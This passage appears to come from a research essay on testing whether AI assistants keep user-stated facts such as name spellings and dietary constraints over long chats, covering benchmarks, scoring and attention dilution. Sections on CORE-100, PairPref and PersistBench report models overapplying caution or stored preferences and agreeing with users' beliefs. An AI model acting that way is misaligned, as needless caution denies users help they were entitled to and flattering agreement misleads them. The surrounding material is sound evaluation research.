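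The different-sex couples in that row are not errors, because a male nurse may marry a woman. No user stated any of these facts. The model's own reply began with the required words, and the error came at most a paragraph later.

Making the nurse a man also raised the share of same-sex couples from nearly zero to about 20%, although the opening does not give the partner's gender. Stating one fact can therefore change the model's default for another, which is a further reason for a no-fact control to remove only one fact at a time.

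An older study points to the same assumption about couples. Sancheti, An and Rudinger (2024), in *On the Influence of Gender and Race in Romantic Relationship Prediction*, changed only the characters' names in film dialogues and asked Llama 2 and Mistral 7B to identify the characters' relationship. The models were less likely to call it romantic when both names suggested the same gender. The dialogues never stated the relationship, so this result is also evidence about a default and does not show what the models would do if a user had said that two men were married.

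### Which names do models prefer?

When language models name characters, they often reuse the same few names. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected 44,782 stories from 20 models in English, Spanish, French and German. When the models were free to choose any name, each model gave its most frequent name to more than a fifth of its characters on average. Elara, Elias and Leo were among the five most frequent names in all four languages.

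These favourites mostly differ from the most popular names in real life. Leo was the only name in the top five for both the stories and the civil registry of the same language. It led both lists in French, but accounted for 16.6% of characters and only 0.7% of births. An evaluator who used popular baby names to predict a model's default would therefore usually be wrong.

The researchers also told each model not to use its 20 most frequent names. The models mostly avoided those names but began repeating new ones. Gemma, for example, used "Hemlock" 44 times. The share of English-language characters with names found in the registry fell from 52.2% to 20.2%. Forbidding a default does not tell the model what to write instead, so "don't write Michael" would be a weaker test of memory than the correct spelling, and probably a less useful reminder.

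This study is about choosing a name. Micheal already has one, and the question is whether the assistant will copy it.

### Copying an unusual spelling

No published test appears to check whether a model keeps an unusual spelling of a name through a long conversation. The closest evidence comes from tasks where the name appears in the text the model is working on. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation*, models modernising old spelling repeatedly changed proper names, despite a rule against it.

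*Towards English* (2026) tested a specialised translation model on legal texts in English and Mizo, a language spoken mainly in north-east India. Of 842 names, places, dates, case numbers and other items that should have stayed exactly the same, the model reproduced 814 (96.7%), left out 13 and altered 15. The alterations included changing some titles of laws to their standard form and respelling some rare names. Copying is therefore usually reliable over a short distance, but some of the errors move toward a more familiar form, as reversion would predict.

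### A spelling test for "Micheal"

A test over many turns could use the birthday conversation. In the first message, the user says, "My son is called Micheal, spelled M-i-c-h-e-a-l," and never types the name again. At turns 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20, the tester forks the conversation and asks for something that needs the son's full name, such as a school form or a coat label. In a separate fork, the tester asks the assistant to spell the name. The same conversation with a boy called Michael serves as the comparison.

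The explicit spelling matters because if the user typed "Micheal" once without comment, the assistant could reasonably take it for a typing error. An evaluator could also run a version without the explanation to see how much it helps, but should not count every "Michael" in that version as a reversion.

A test can separate reversion from copying by having the user mention a cousin called Mikael at turn 14. If the assistant then calls the son "Mikael", it has probably copied the cousin's name, whereas "Michael" matches the model's default. If the cousin were also called Michael, the two errors would look the same.

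The scoring has to be exact. Many programs compare names with a similarity score that allows small differences, which is sensible when the aim is to identify a person. For example, *AgentDoxx* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can identify people in anonymised texts, accepts a name if its Jaro–Winkler similarity to the right answer is at least 0.80. This measure, which runs from 0 to 1, counts letters that appear in roughly the same place in both names, subtracts a little for letters in a different order, and adds a bonus for a shared beginning.

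Under this rule, "Michael" would pass as a correct spelling of "Micheal" with a score of 0.97. It would score higher than "Micheel" (0.94) because the measure treats swapped letters as a minor difference. "Mitchell" would also pass, at 0.90, while "Mike" would narrowly fail, at 0.78, unless it was on a list of accepted nicknames.

The evaluator should instead look for the exact string, allowing for capitals and endings such as "Micheal's", and sort the replies into categories. The counts in this table are invented, for 200 replies at turn 20:

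| What the reply calls the boy | Category | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Micheal | Correct | 150 |
| Michael | Default | 24 |
| Mikael | Copied from the cousin | 4 |
| Micheel, Mitchell | Other misspelling | 2 |
| Mike, Mikey | Nickname only | 8 |
| "Your son", or a blank space | Name avoided | 12 |

The assistant wrote a full name in 180 replies and spelled it correctly in 150 of them, or 83%. Of the 30 errors, 24 matched the default, so the default-directed error share is 80%. If its list had included both nicknames, the rule with the 0.80 threshold would have accepted 188 of the 200 replies, for a success rate of 94%.

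Some replies will contain more than one spelling. A letter with "Micheal" three times and "Michael" once should count as a default error, because the parent would still have to correct it. The evaluator can also record where in the letter the error occurs.

Nicknames need a separate category because they don't show which spelling the assistant would have used. "Mike" is short for both Michael and Micheal, so counting it as correct would hide possible reversions, and counting it as wrong would exaggerate them. The frequency of nicknames is still worth reporting because a parent may dislike one that nobody in the family uses. If the user has called the boy Mikey, that nickname is fine on a party invitation but not on a form that asks for his full name. If the user has said that the boy hates being called Mike, that is another stated fact and needs its own test.

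The rest of the test set should include other kinds of unusual spelling, and the scoring may need to change to handle them. Mozo Quesada and colleagues removed accents and capitals before counting names, which is reasonable for finding repeated characters, but in a spelling test, removing accents would make "Siobhan" look like a correct copy of "Siobhán".

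## Personal constraints the user does not repeat

A school form has a field for a name, which gives the assistant a reason to look for the spelling. It may get no such cue for the fact about rice. Suppose that at turn 20 the user asks for a gluten-free birthday cake recipe because one of the guests has coeliac disease. Many gluten-free flour mixes are largely rice flour. The request mentions neither rice nor Micheal's diet, so the assistant has to notice on its own that the fact is relevant.

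A safe recipe depends on four steps, any of which can fail:

| Step | How it can fail | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the fact | The sentence about rice is missing from what the model reads | Inspect the model's input |
| Judging it relevant | The model treats the cake as a question about gluten only | Remind the model to consider what the user has said |
| Linking it to the request | The model doesn't connect gluten-free flour with rice | Ask in a new chat what the flour usually contains |
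| Letting it change the answer | The model mentions Micheal's diet, then lists rice flour | Read the whole reply |

The middle two steps are hard to separate, because the model is unlikely to recall Micheal's diet until it identifies what is in the flour. If it can't identify the contents, it will give its usual recipe. This looks like reversion, but restating the fact won't help. If the no-fact control shows that the model's usual gluten-free cake uses ground almonds, the request doesn't test whether the fact survived.

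### The effect of a reminder

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced PrefEval, an early large test of this kind. It pairs 1,000 preferences with later requests for which a generic answer would probably be wrong. For example, one user dislikes jazz and later asks for travel recommendations in New Orleans. The researchers inserted up to about 100,000 tokens of real chats on other subjects between the preference and the request.

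With no filler, six models from 2023 and 2024 respected an explicitly stated preference in 62–80% of replies. After ten turns of filler, or about 3,000 tokens, they did so in only 10–17%. (The paper's abstract puts most models below 10% at that point, which fits its results for preferences that users only implied.)

At ten turns, adding a single sentence reminding the model to consider the user's preferences raised Claude 3 Sonnet from 13% to 99%, and four of the other five models to between 85% and 93%. These models evidently still had the preference and could apply it, so most of their failures without the reminder came at the second step. The reminder helped less at greater distances. At 103,000 tokens, Claude 3 Sonnet reached only 55% with it.

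Later models did better when few turns separated the preference from the request. On restaurant requests, OpenAI's o3 respected the preference 71% of the time after ten turns but 5% after 300. With a reminder, the figure at 300 turns was 43%. More recently, *Towards Natural Personalization* found a clear decline between 2,000 and 142,000 tokens, which was more obvious in the GPT-5 series than in the other models.

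Reminders and similar prompts also changed the type of error. Without them, models mostly gave generic suggestions that did not reflect the preference. With them, models sometimes acknowledged the preference and then broke it, invented a different one, or declined to answer. Stating several preferences, even unrelated ones, improved adherence to the first. A conversation that mentions Micheal's name, parents and diet may therefore be an easier test than one that mentions only his diet.

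Repeating a medical fact at the end of the prompt can show whether a model overlooked it. *RxEval* (2026), a benchmark of medication choices, tested this on 137 cases in which two Gemini models had chosen a drug from the patient's allergy list. Repeating the list fixed 117 of them. Evaluators should also re-run the unchanged prompt, because some errors disappear on a second attempt anyway.

### Facts that do not resemble the request

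Retrieval is another obstacle for assistants that remember users between conversations. Many store notes outside the context window and retrieve the ones most similar to each request. The language model receives only the retrieved notes, so it may not get a relevant note that doesn't look much like the request, such as a note about rice when the request is about gluten.

*Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces InMind, a benchmark of 125 cases in which the right answer depends on a personal fact the user does not repeat. In one, a user with a tree-nut allergy asks for a macaron recipe, and macarons contain almond flour. In another, a cat owner asks about lilies for a centrepiece, and many lilies are poisonous to cats. The researchers discarded 700 of their 1,000 candidate cases because the fact too obviously resembled the request, and experts checked the rest.

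Each fact appeared in the middle of a long history, with 38 further sessions after it. The researchers then asked for the fact directly and, separately, made the indirect request. As a control, they gave the model only the fact and the request. GPT-5-mini wrote all the answers:

| What supplied the fact | Direct question right | Fact reached the model on the indirect request | Indirect request right |
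|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers, next to the request | – | 100% | 84.0% |
| MemoryOS, the best of six memory systems | 96.8% | 7.2% | 14.4% |
| A simple search of the old conversations | 97.6% | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| A profile that the model always sees | 98.4% | – | 68.8% |

Retrieval failed, even though the model usually had the necessary knowledge and the systems had stored the facts. The profile, a text file of up to 200 lines that software rewrote after every session, avoided this problem because the model saw it before any request arrived. MemoryOS also keeps a profile, but it rarely contained the decisive fact.

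Some right answers did not depend on the fact. With the memory system HippoRAG 2, the fact reached the model in only 1 of 125 cases, yet 11 answers passed. At least ten must have passed for another reason, such as a general warning about nuts, so a system may score 10% on this benchmark without using memory.

InMind is weaker evidence about a single conversation of twenty turns, where the model normally receives the whole conversation without a retriever. The 84% came from a prompt containing only the fact and the request, so it doesn't show how often a model would make the connection after a long chat. GPT-5-mini also judged its own answers, though that could hardly explain a gap of about 70 points.

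### Checking that the fact reached the model

A model can lose a fact even when the user's screen still shows the whole conversation. The model stores intermediate results for every token in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess the conversation for each reply. On a phone, the cache can outgrow the available memory, so the software may have to discard most of it.

*Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?* (Zhu, Lin et al., 2026) describes PA-Bench, which tests whether a model recalls facts that the user mentions in passing. In each of its 100 conversations, the user makes 30 everyday requests and mentions two important facts, such as a drug allergy or an emergency contact. Questions about the facts come at the end. With the full cache, the small model Qwen2.5-7B recalled 97% of the facts. With a fifth of the cache, it recalled 0% or 1%, depending on which of five methods was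 used to select what to keep.

Many earlier tests let the software see the final question before choosing what to keep. The two best methods preserved 83% and 87% of the facts in that setup, but a real assistant cannot know in advance what the user will ask.

The researchers had planted the facts, so they knew which parts of the cache held them and could log whether those parts survived compression. None survived when the cache was cut to a fifth of its original size, so these errors come from lost information, not reversion to the model's defaults. The most successful method brought recall back to 43% when it kept 40% of the cache and to 96.5% when it kept 80%, though compression saved little space at 80%.

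In 196 of 198 failures, the model asked the user to supply the fact again, and it never invented a different drug or contact. That is a fairly safe way to fail, but the direct question had made it clear that something was missing. A request for a gluten-free cake contains no such hint, so a model that had lost the fact about rice would probably give its usual recipe, the same result as a reversion.

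The evaluator should record the input the model received for the failed request. If the software sends the whole conversation, it is enough to search that input for the sentence in which the user stated the constraint. For a memory system, Li, Du and colleagues had a judge read the model's input, but not its answer, and decide whether the input contained the fact. For a compressed cache, the evaluator needs a log like PA-Bench's, which requires access to the software.

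When an assistant retrieves its memories, a correct answer to a recall probe does not show that the fact would reach the model on an indirect request. Asking "What can't my son eat?" may cause the system to fetch the note about rice, which the cake request would not have done. In InMind, the systems could answer the direct question in most cases where the fact never reached the model on the indirect request.

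An evaluator can locate the source of a failure by supplying the missing pieces one at a time. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) did this for 722 cases in which GPT-4o-mini, using a memory system called Mem0, could recall a preference but did not act on it. Adding the original piece of conversation to the prompt fixed 30.7% of the failures. Replacing that piece with a plain statement of the preference fixed another 53.0%, and the remaining 16.2% persisted. When the user had stated the preference outright, retrieval was the most common problem, accounting for 48.7% of failures.

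The same study tested 1,000 preferences on 16 systems. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole history in its context window, acted on only about two thirds of the preferences it could recall. Systems were least likely to act on facts about health. The study also compared preferences that fitted demographic stereotypes with ones that contradicted them. Without a memory system, GPT-4o-mini acted more often on the preferences it remembered if they were stereotypical, as a pull toward defaults would predict. With memory systems, the pattern reversed. This is weaker evidence than a comparison of typical twins because the two groups contained different preferences.

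### Constraints that nobody states

An evaluator can also test the link to world knowledge without any personal fact. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), which extends the car-wash puzzle used in *BrainBench*. It tested 14 models on 500 everyday questions in which an obvious cue, such as a short distance, often suggests the wrong choice. The constraint that rules out that choice is usually unstated, such as the need to have the car at the car wash.

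On the 142 basic questions where a constraint applied, the models were right 84.2% of the time on average, ranging from 70.6% to 93.5%. They did much worse when the constraint was that an object had to be present, as at the car wash, averaging 61.5%. GPT-5.4 scored 60.6% on these questions and Llama 4 Scout 29.4%. On 19 scenarios written in three versions, accuracy was also lower with a strong cue (70.0%) than with a weak one (84.3%).

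A separate experiment on seven open-weight models helps explain this. The researchers varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly each model preferred walking to a car wash and to a coffee shop. The preference declined similarly with distance for both errands. Needing the car lowered this preference by a roughly constant amount, which in six models was too small to change the answer at short distances. GPT-OSS-120B got the car wash right, but largely because its preference for walking was already weak.

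### When the fact should not matter

An assistant that warned about rice in every reply could pass all of these tests, but the warnings would be tiresome and sometimes wrong. For example, risotto is a good suggestion if the user asks for a dinner for two while Micheal is at his gran's.

HOB includes 141 questions rewritten to remove the constraint. On these questions, accuracy fell for 11 of the 14 models, to an average of 73.9%, which suggests some models had learned to favour the cautious option. Li, Zhang and colleagues caution that HOB cannot establish this. Of the 100 pairs they audited, only 4 differed by a minimal edit, and the model that judged the answers had seen the constraint.

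They therefore built CORE-100, a set of 100 closely matched pairs. Changing "couch" to "lamp", for instance, removes the problem of an object too heavy to carry. Let *p*A be how often a model chooses the cautious action when the constraint applies, and *p*R how often it does so when the constraint is gone. The difference is the model's selectivity:

*S* = *p*A − *p*R

A model that always chooses the cautious action scores 1 − 1 = 0, the same as one that never does. These are the results for four of the ten models, and for the people who validated the questions:

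| | Cautious when needed (*p*A) | Cautious when not needed (*p*R) | Selectivity (*S*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on questions with an active constraint but fourth on selectivity. All ten models were more likely to apply an absent constraint than to miss a real one. The same method can test remedies, such as asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions before answering. This had improved its results on HOB, but on CORE-100 it mainly made the model more cautious where caution was unnecessary.

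For stored personal preferences, overuse appears to be much more common. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) contains 1,227 pairs of situations in which the same preference and request call for different answers. In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. The user can afford any coffee in one situation, but in the other the user's credit covers only the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later.

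When the eight models wrote their own replies, they followed the preference in both situations in 71.0% (GPT-6 Astra) to 92.0% (Grok 4.6) of the pairs. They handled both situations properly in only 3.6–18.3%. When the researchers withheld the preference, the replies seldom matched it, so the models' defaults do not explain the result. The models did far better on multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 5 chose correctly in both situations 66.4% of the time, compared with 9.3% when it wrote its own replies, perhaps because the options reminded it that it could set the preference aside.

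*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes cases where a stored memory has no bearing on the request. Models sometimes applied a user's characteristics to other people, which would be like assuming that Micheal's cousin can't eat rice either. Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 53% for irrelevant memories, 97.8% for memories of beliefs or traits that encouraged the model to agree with the user, and 16.5% on a control set where the memories were useful.

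The first two figures overstate how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for examples that made models fail and counted a failure if any of three replies was bad. The comparison between remedies is more informative. When software passed on only memories that closely resembled the request, failures from irrelevant memories fell from 50% to 0%, but failures to use helpful ones rose from 20% to 97%. An evaluator who measured only the first kind of failure could mistake an assistant that ignores its memories for a careful one.

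### Scoring use and overuse

The judge needs different instructions for different requests. For health conditions, *LUCid* (2026) tells its judge to assess whether the reply is safe and to ignore whether it mentions the condition. An assistant therefore can't pass by noting Micheal's diet and then recommending rice flour. But *LUCid* also tells the judge to treat any plausible risk as unsafe, which would be too strict for the dinner for two.

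CORE-100 shows that a shared set of instructions can mislead a judge. When GPT-5.4 judged replies with a description of the constraint in its prompt, it rejected 95 of 96 correct answers to questions that no longer included the constraint. It made no mistakes when given only the question, the right answer and the reply.

Model judges also confuse neglect of user information with overuse. Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026) found in *PersEvalBench* that people recognised 94.4% of replies that had neglected relevant information about the user, while the best model judge recognised 63.9%. The judges often detected an error but classified it as overuse. Asking a narrower question, such as whether the recipe contains rice, may avoid some of this confusion.

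### Facts that have changed

A fact can also become outdated without the user saying so. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) simulated 360 users whose preferences changed over six months because of life events. One restaurant owner liked advice in the form of stories, then ran for city council and came to prefer step-by-step plans. She mentioned the election but never restated how she wanted her advice. Models read histories averaging about 163,000 tokens and chose among five replies, one of which often suited the old preference.

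The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the 4,245 questions correctly, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. When models were wrong about a changed preference, they picked the outdated option 38.2% of the time on average, compared with the 25% expected from choosing among the wrong answers at random. Shorter histories did not remove the effect.

The way the researchers selected questions probably lowered the scores. They kept only questions that five models all got wrong without the history, a kind of no-fact control. A model that ignored the history would tend to repeat those wrong answers and could easily score below 20%. The changes were also debatable, since the majority vote of human annotators was right on only 56–64% of the questions. Accuracy was just 2.9 points lower on changed preferences than on stable ones, so the changes don't explain most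 of the difficulty. Models seem to handle changes much better when users state them outright, as Zhu and Yuan found with revoked constraints.

Evaluators can tell an outdated answer from a reversion only if the old fact, the new fact and the default all differ. In the rice example, the new fact matches the default. Once the allergist has cleared Micheal to eat rice, a model that suggests risotto may have followed the update or reverted to the default. Micheal's name is a better test because it can have three different spellings. If the user says at turn 12 that the family has decided to use the Irish spelling, "Mícheál", then "Micheal" at turn 20 is outdated and "Michael" is a reversion.

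## Attention to early turns and the position of the fact

A common explanation for reversion is that the model attends less to the user's first message as the conversation grows, until its default takes over. Researchers can test parts of this explanation by recording and altering attention weights, at least in models whose parameters are public.

### How a fact's share of attention shrinks

A model contains many attention heads, and each one weights the tokens in the window separately. It first gives every token *j* a score and then turns the scores into weights:

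- Score: *s*ⱼ = (*q* · *k*ⱼ) ÷ √*d*
- Attention weight: αⱼ = exp(*s*ⱼ) ÷ Σ exp(*s*ᵢ), where the sum runs over all tokens *i* in the window
- Share of the fact: π = the sum of αⱼ over the fact's tokens
- Output of the head: the sum of αⱼ*v*ⱼ over all tokens

Here *q* (the query) is a list of *d* numbers computed from the current token, and *k*ⱼ (the key) and *v*ⱼ (the value) are lists computed from token *j*. The weights add up to 1, so one token's weight can rise only if the weights of others fall.

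Suppose the sentence about Micheal's two fathers takes up 20 tokens. If every token has the same score, attention is uniform and the sentence's share is 20 divided by the number of tokens in the window. The table compares this with a head that scores the sentence's tokens higher than all the others:

| Tokens in the window | Share with equal scores | Share if the fact scores 5 higher | Advantage needed for a 50% share |
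|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10% | 94% | 2.2 |
| 2,000 | 1% | 60% | 4.6 |
| 20,000 | 0.1% | 13% | 6.9 |

Under uniform attention, a 20-token fact would receive about 0.25% of the attention after twenty turns of about 400 tokens each. If the fact's tokens have pre-softmax scores 5 higher than those of other tokens, each gets about 148 times the weight of a token outside the fact. The fact's share at 20,000 tokens is then higher than its share at 200 tokens under uniform attention.

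A token with a fixed score advantage still receives a smaller share of attention as the context window fills. To hold half of the attention, its advantage must grow by about 2.3 with every tenfold increase in length. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) and *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) both derive this logarithmic requirement. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if the scores are bounded above and below, every token's weight must eventually shrink in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of tokens. How soon this happens depends on how far apart the scores can be.

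Trained language models distribute attention unevenly. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), in LLaMA and other widely used models the first token often gets the highest attention weight in 98% of heads, although it carries little information. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

Other heads specialise in fetching information. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) found that fewer than 5% of heads are largely responsible for finding relevant passages in a long text. In Llama 2 7B, 12 heads attended to the required information however the context changed. Disabling the retrieval heads made models miss the information and invent answers, while disabling other heads at random did not. Retrieval heads also keep their role over long distances. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) identified them using 8,000-token inputs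 to models that read both text and images. Disabling the same heads at 100,000 to 131,000 tokens cut text retrieval to 9.1%.

An average over all heads can hide a few heads that attend strongly to the fact. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 heads, so if 12 of them put all their attention on Micheal's fathers and the rest put none there, the average share would be only 1.2%.

### Self-chats and split-softmax

The best-known evidence linking fading attention to behaviour comes from older models. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave two copies of a chatbot different system prompts and had them talk to each other for eight rounds. One copy played the user, and the other was the agent being tested. The agent might be instructed to always reply in French.

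At each round, the researchers replaced the user's message with a probe question, such as what the agent would do in London as a tourist, and had the agent answer it. The original conversation continued without the probe, so this was an early example of a forked probe. A short program scored each answer from 0 to 1, for example by estimating the probability that it was in French.

In 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its system prompt less and less as the conversations went on. It also began to follow the other speaker's instruction, which it could have picked up only from that speaker's messages. GPT-3.5 did better, but its score still dropped by 10%. The 100 system prompts included some facts to remember, but the researchers did not measure the models' defaults. Since part of the drift was imitation of the other speaker, the drift resembles copying a distractor's pronoun at least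 as much as it resembles reverting to a default.

Li and colleagues then measured the share of attention on the system prompt in 12 conversations. The share stayed almost level while the agent wrote a reply and dropped sharply between replies. If attention were uniform, the share would have declined smoothly with every new token, whoever wrote it.

They offer a geometric explanation. In a simplified model, they prove that the internal representations of the tokens the model writes stay close to a narrow cone set by the prompt, while the user's tokens can widen the cone. This fits the plateaus and drops, but the proof covers only the size of the cone, not how the tokens are distributed inside it.

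The attention measurements came from a single head of LLaMA2-7B, but the drift was measured in a model ten times as large. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they observed "merely the co-occurrence" of the two declines. Many other things change over eight rounds, including how many examples of its own style the partner has given.

Split-softmax changes the attention weights directly. It raises the system prompt's share of attention from π to π*ᵏ*, where *k* is between 0 and 1. With *k* = 0.5, for example, a share of 1% becomes 10%. The method multiplies the weight of each system prompt token by π*ᵏ* ÷ π and the weight of every other token by (1 − π*ᵏ*) ÷ (1 − π), so the weights still add up to 1.

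Split-softmax made LLaMA2-chat-70B follow its instructions better but somewhat lowered its accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. For the same loss of accuracy, it did as well as or better than two alternatives, one of which simply repeated the system prompt before some of the user's messages. Split-softmax worked better in the earlier rounds and repetition in the later ones. The experiment shows that extra attention to an instruction can improve adherence, but not that lost attention caused the drift, because strengthening an instruction could help regardless of the cause.

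Two later results suggest that dilution is at most part of the cause. *DIAL* (2026) tested a method that steers a model toward a chosen trait at every token, and so should depend less on a distant instruction. The trait's score still fell from 1.13 at turn 2 to 0.69 at turn 10. Kruthof's *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) scored DriftBench proposals after each turn. When the user pressed for changes, 88% of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's decline in adherence between turns 1 and 5 came at turn 2. When the user wrote only "Continue", there was no such drop, although those conversations grew longer too. The recall probes also showed that the model could still recall the brief.

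### How a prompt fades inside a model

A more direct approach is to look for traces of the prompt in the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, ran models on pairs of prompts, such as one in which it is raining in Paris and one in which it is snowing. The same passage of Wikipedia text followed both prompts, so any remaining difference between the hidden states in that passage had to come from the prompt.

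The difference shrank roughly as a power law:

difference after *t* tokens ∝ *t*^(−α)

Here α is an exponent, not an attention weight. If attention were uniform, a prompt's share of it would shrink with an exponent of 1 as length increased. In trained models, the exponents were about 0.55 to 0.7 beyond the first layers. At 0.6, each tenfold increase in length cuts the difference to a quarter, so about 6% of it remains when length grows from 20 tokens to 2,000.

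The decline is slower than under uniform attention partly because the tokens just after the prompt absorb some of its information, and later tokens can read it from them. Xiang calls this relay. In untrained networks, relay carried most of the late difference beyond the first layer, and the exponents were only about 0.2 to 0.5. Training weakened relay, so the prompt's effect declined faster in trained models than in untrained ones.

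The effect of changing one word faded about as fast as the effect of replacing the whole sentence. In the last measured layer of Pythia-160M, a small trained model, the exponents were 0.69 and 0.70. The size of the change affects the size of the initial difference, which may put a fact as small as two swapped letters in a name at a disadvantage.

Xiang also proves that, under certain conditions and for large enough *t*, the difference is at most a constant times *P*(log *t*)^(*L*−1) ÷ *t*, where *P* is the number of tokens in the prompt and *L* is the number of layers in the model. However, the constant is so large that this limit is informative only when *t* is far greater than *P* multiplied by exp(Δ), where Δ is the gap between the highest and lowest attention scores. In the early layers of trained Pythia-160M, Δ was typically 17 to 18, which makes exp(Δ) more than 10 million, while the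 longest measurements covered about 2,000 tokens. The theorem therefore neither predicts nor contradicts the measured exponents.

### Boosting attention to the prompt

To test whether dilution causes the fading, Xiang added a bonus to the prompt's attention scores that grew with the logarithm of the text's length, enough at full strength to cancel the dilution of uniform attention. A placebo gave an equally strong bonus to a stretch of the same length at the start of the Wikipedia text. These are the results for trained Pythia-160M. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so an increase is a cost:

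| Strength of the bonus | Exponent, bonus on the prompt | Perplexity | Exponent, placebo | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | – | 0.65 | – |
| Half | 0.48 | +2.6% | 0.63 | +1.3% |
| Full | 0.25 | +16.1% | 0.53 | +10.3% |

This is stronger evidence than the split-softmax experiment because the placebo also disturbed the model's attention but did not preserve the prompt to the same degree. There is a good case that dilution contributes to the fading in these small networks. But the experiment measured this as a difference between hidden states, and the effect on what a model writes was less clear.

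Xiang told Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to answer only in French and had it write 2,048 tokens. The share of outputs entirely in French rose from 31% to 94% with a half-strength bonus. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, it rose from 84% to between 94% and 100%, but the model also echoed the instruction more often. The share of outputs that referred to the instruction in their second half rose from 19% to between 56% and 69%, though much of this was filler written after the story had ended. A constant bonus of the same average size worked equally well with less echoing.

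The test closest to a real conversation had eight turns, with a user who wrote in English and kept asking for the next chapter of a story. Without a bonus, the larger Qwen model stayed in French throughout 78% of conversations. Growing bonuses raised this to 84% and 91% at the two strengths tested, and constant bonuses raised it to 84% and 88%. With 32 conversations per condition, the largest gain was about four conversations, so Xiang treats the differences as trends. If dilution over the turns were the main problem, a bonus that grows with the text should work better than a constant one. The growing bonus showed no clear advantage, but the test was too small to rule one out.

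The models Xiang tested had between 160 million and 1.5 billion parameters. They were small enough to run on a laptop and far smaller than a commercial assistant. Only the French tests used models trained to follow instructions, and that training might change how quickly a prompt loses its influence.

The design also limits what we can conclude about Micheal from the fading. The Wikipedia passages were unrelated to the prompts, so the models had no reason to use them. While an assistant works out bus times at turn 15, its hidden states may carry almost no trace of the boy's fathers, but a request for a note to his teacher could still lead its retrieval heads back to the sentence. The fading would explain reversion only if the model also failed to retrieve the fact when a request depended on it.

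Finally, Xiang let the models write freely and tested what a simple program could infer about the prompt from their text. After 512 tokens, the program could no longer detect a changed detail, but it could identify the prompt's language with 81% accuracy for Qwen and 84% for Pythia, compared with 50% for guessing. The language persisted because each new sentence followed others in the same language. Similarly, a correct "Micheal" in the invitation may preserve the spelling after the user's own sentence has lost its influence. When Qwen did switch languages, it mostly switched to Chinese, its dominant language, which looks much like reversion.

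### Does an early fact have an advantage?

The user states the facts about Micheal at the start of the conversation, and the evidence is mixed on whether that position helps. In *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) placed a short passage at the beginning, middle or end of irrelevant text and asked six open-weight models true-or-false questions about it. They varied the total length from 6% to 100% of each model's context window. When the input filled up to half of the window, models did best with passages at the beginning or end, a pattern known as "lost in the middle". As the input grew beyond half, accuracy for passages at the beginning fell to the level of the middle or below it. The advantage of passages at the end grew until the input filled half the window, then levelled off.

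Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2025), in *Lost-in-the-Later*, found instead that models drew most on the first quarter of the sentences they were given and least on the last. They gave six models up to 50 short sentences about a topic, followed by the request "With this information, tell me about" and the topic's name, and traced the statements in each reply to the sentences that supported them. Shuffling the sentences changed the distribution by only about 5%, so the effect did not depend on articles putting their most important facts first.

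| | Veseli and colleagues | Tao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Judge whether a statement is true | Write about a topic |
| What a good answer needs | One particular passage | A selection of many sentences |
| Length of the input | 6–100% of a window of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens | Up to 50 short sentences |
| Text that models used best | Beginning and end, then mainly the end in longer inputs | Beginning |

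Length explains part of the disagreement. Fifty short sentences fill only a small part of a modern context window, and Veseli and colleagues also found an advantage for the beginning when the input was short relative to the window. But they found one for the end as well, and Tao and colleagues did not, so the task probably matters too. A model writing an overview can start with the first sentences and finish before it has covered the last, without making a mistake. Models used the sentences much more evenly when instructed to, which suggests that they could read the later ones and had left them out. Laban and colleagues studied a third kind of task, summarizing documents that arrived over several turns, and found that models neglected the middle turns.

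Theoretical work gives reasons to expect bias towards both early and recent text. Each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so early tokens can influence the latest one along many routes. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows that this favours the beginning more strongly with more layers, while common ways of encoding the distance between tokens favour nearby text. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derives a preference for both ends before any training. Training adds its own effects, and in *Lost in the Middle* (2025) the preference for recent items matched tasks that demand short-term recall. The balance may also vary within one model, since *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) found that the influence of recent words grew from layer to layer and that early content words had more influence than early function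 words, such as "the".

For Micheal, these results are mildly reassuring. Twenty turns total about 8,000 tokens, which is 6% of a 128,000-token window and less of a larger one. That is well within the range where Veseli and colleagues found an advantage for information at the beginning. But neither study used conversations or asked a model to apply a fact that the request left out.

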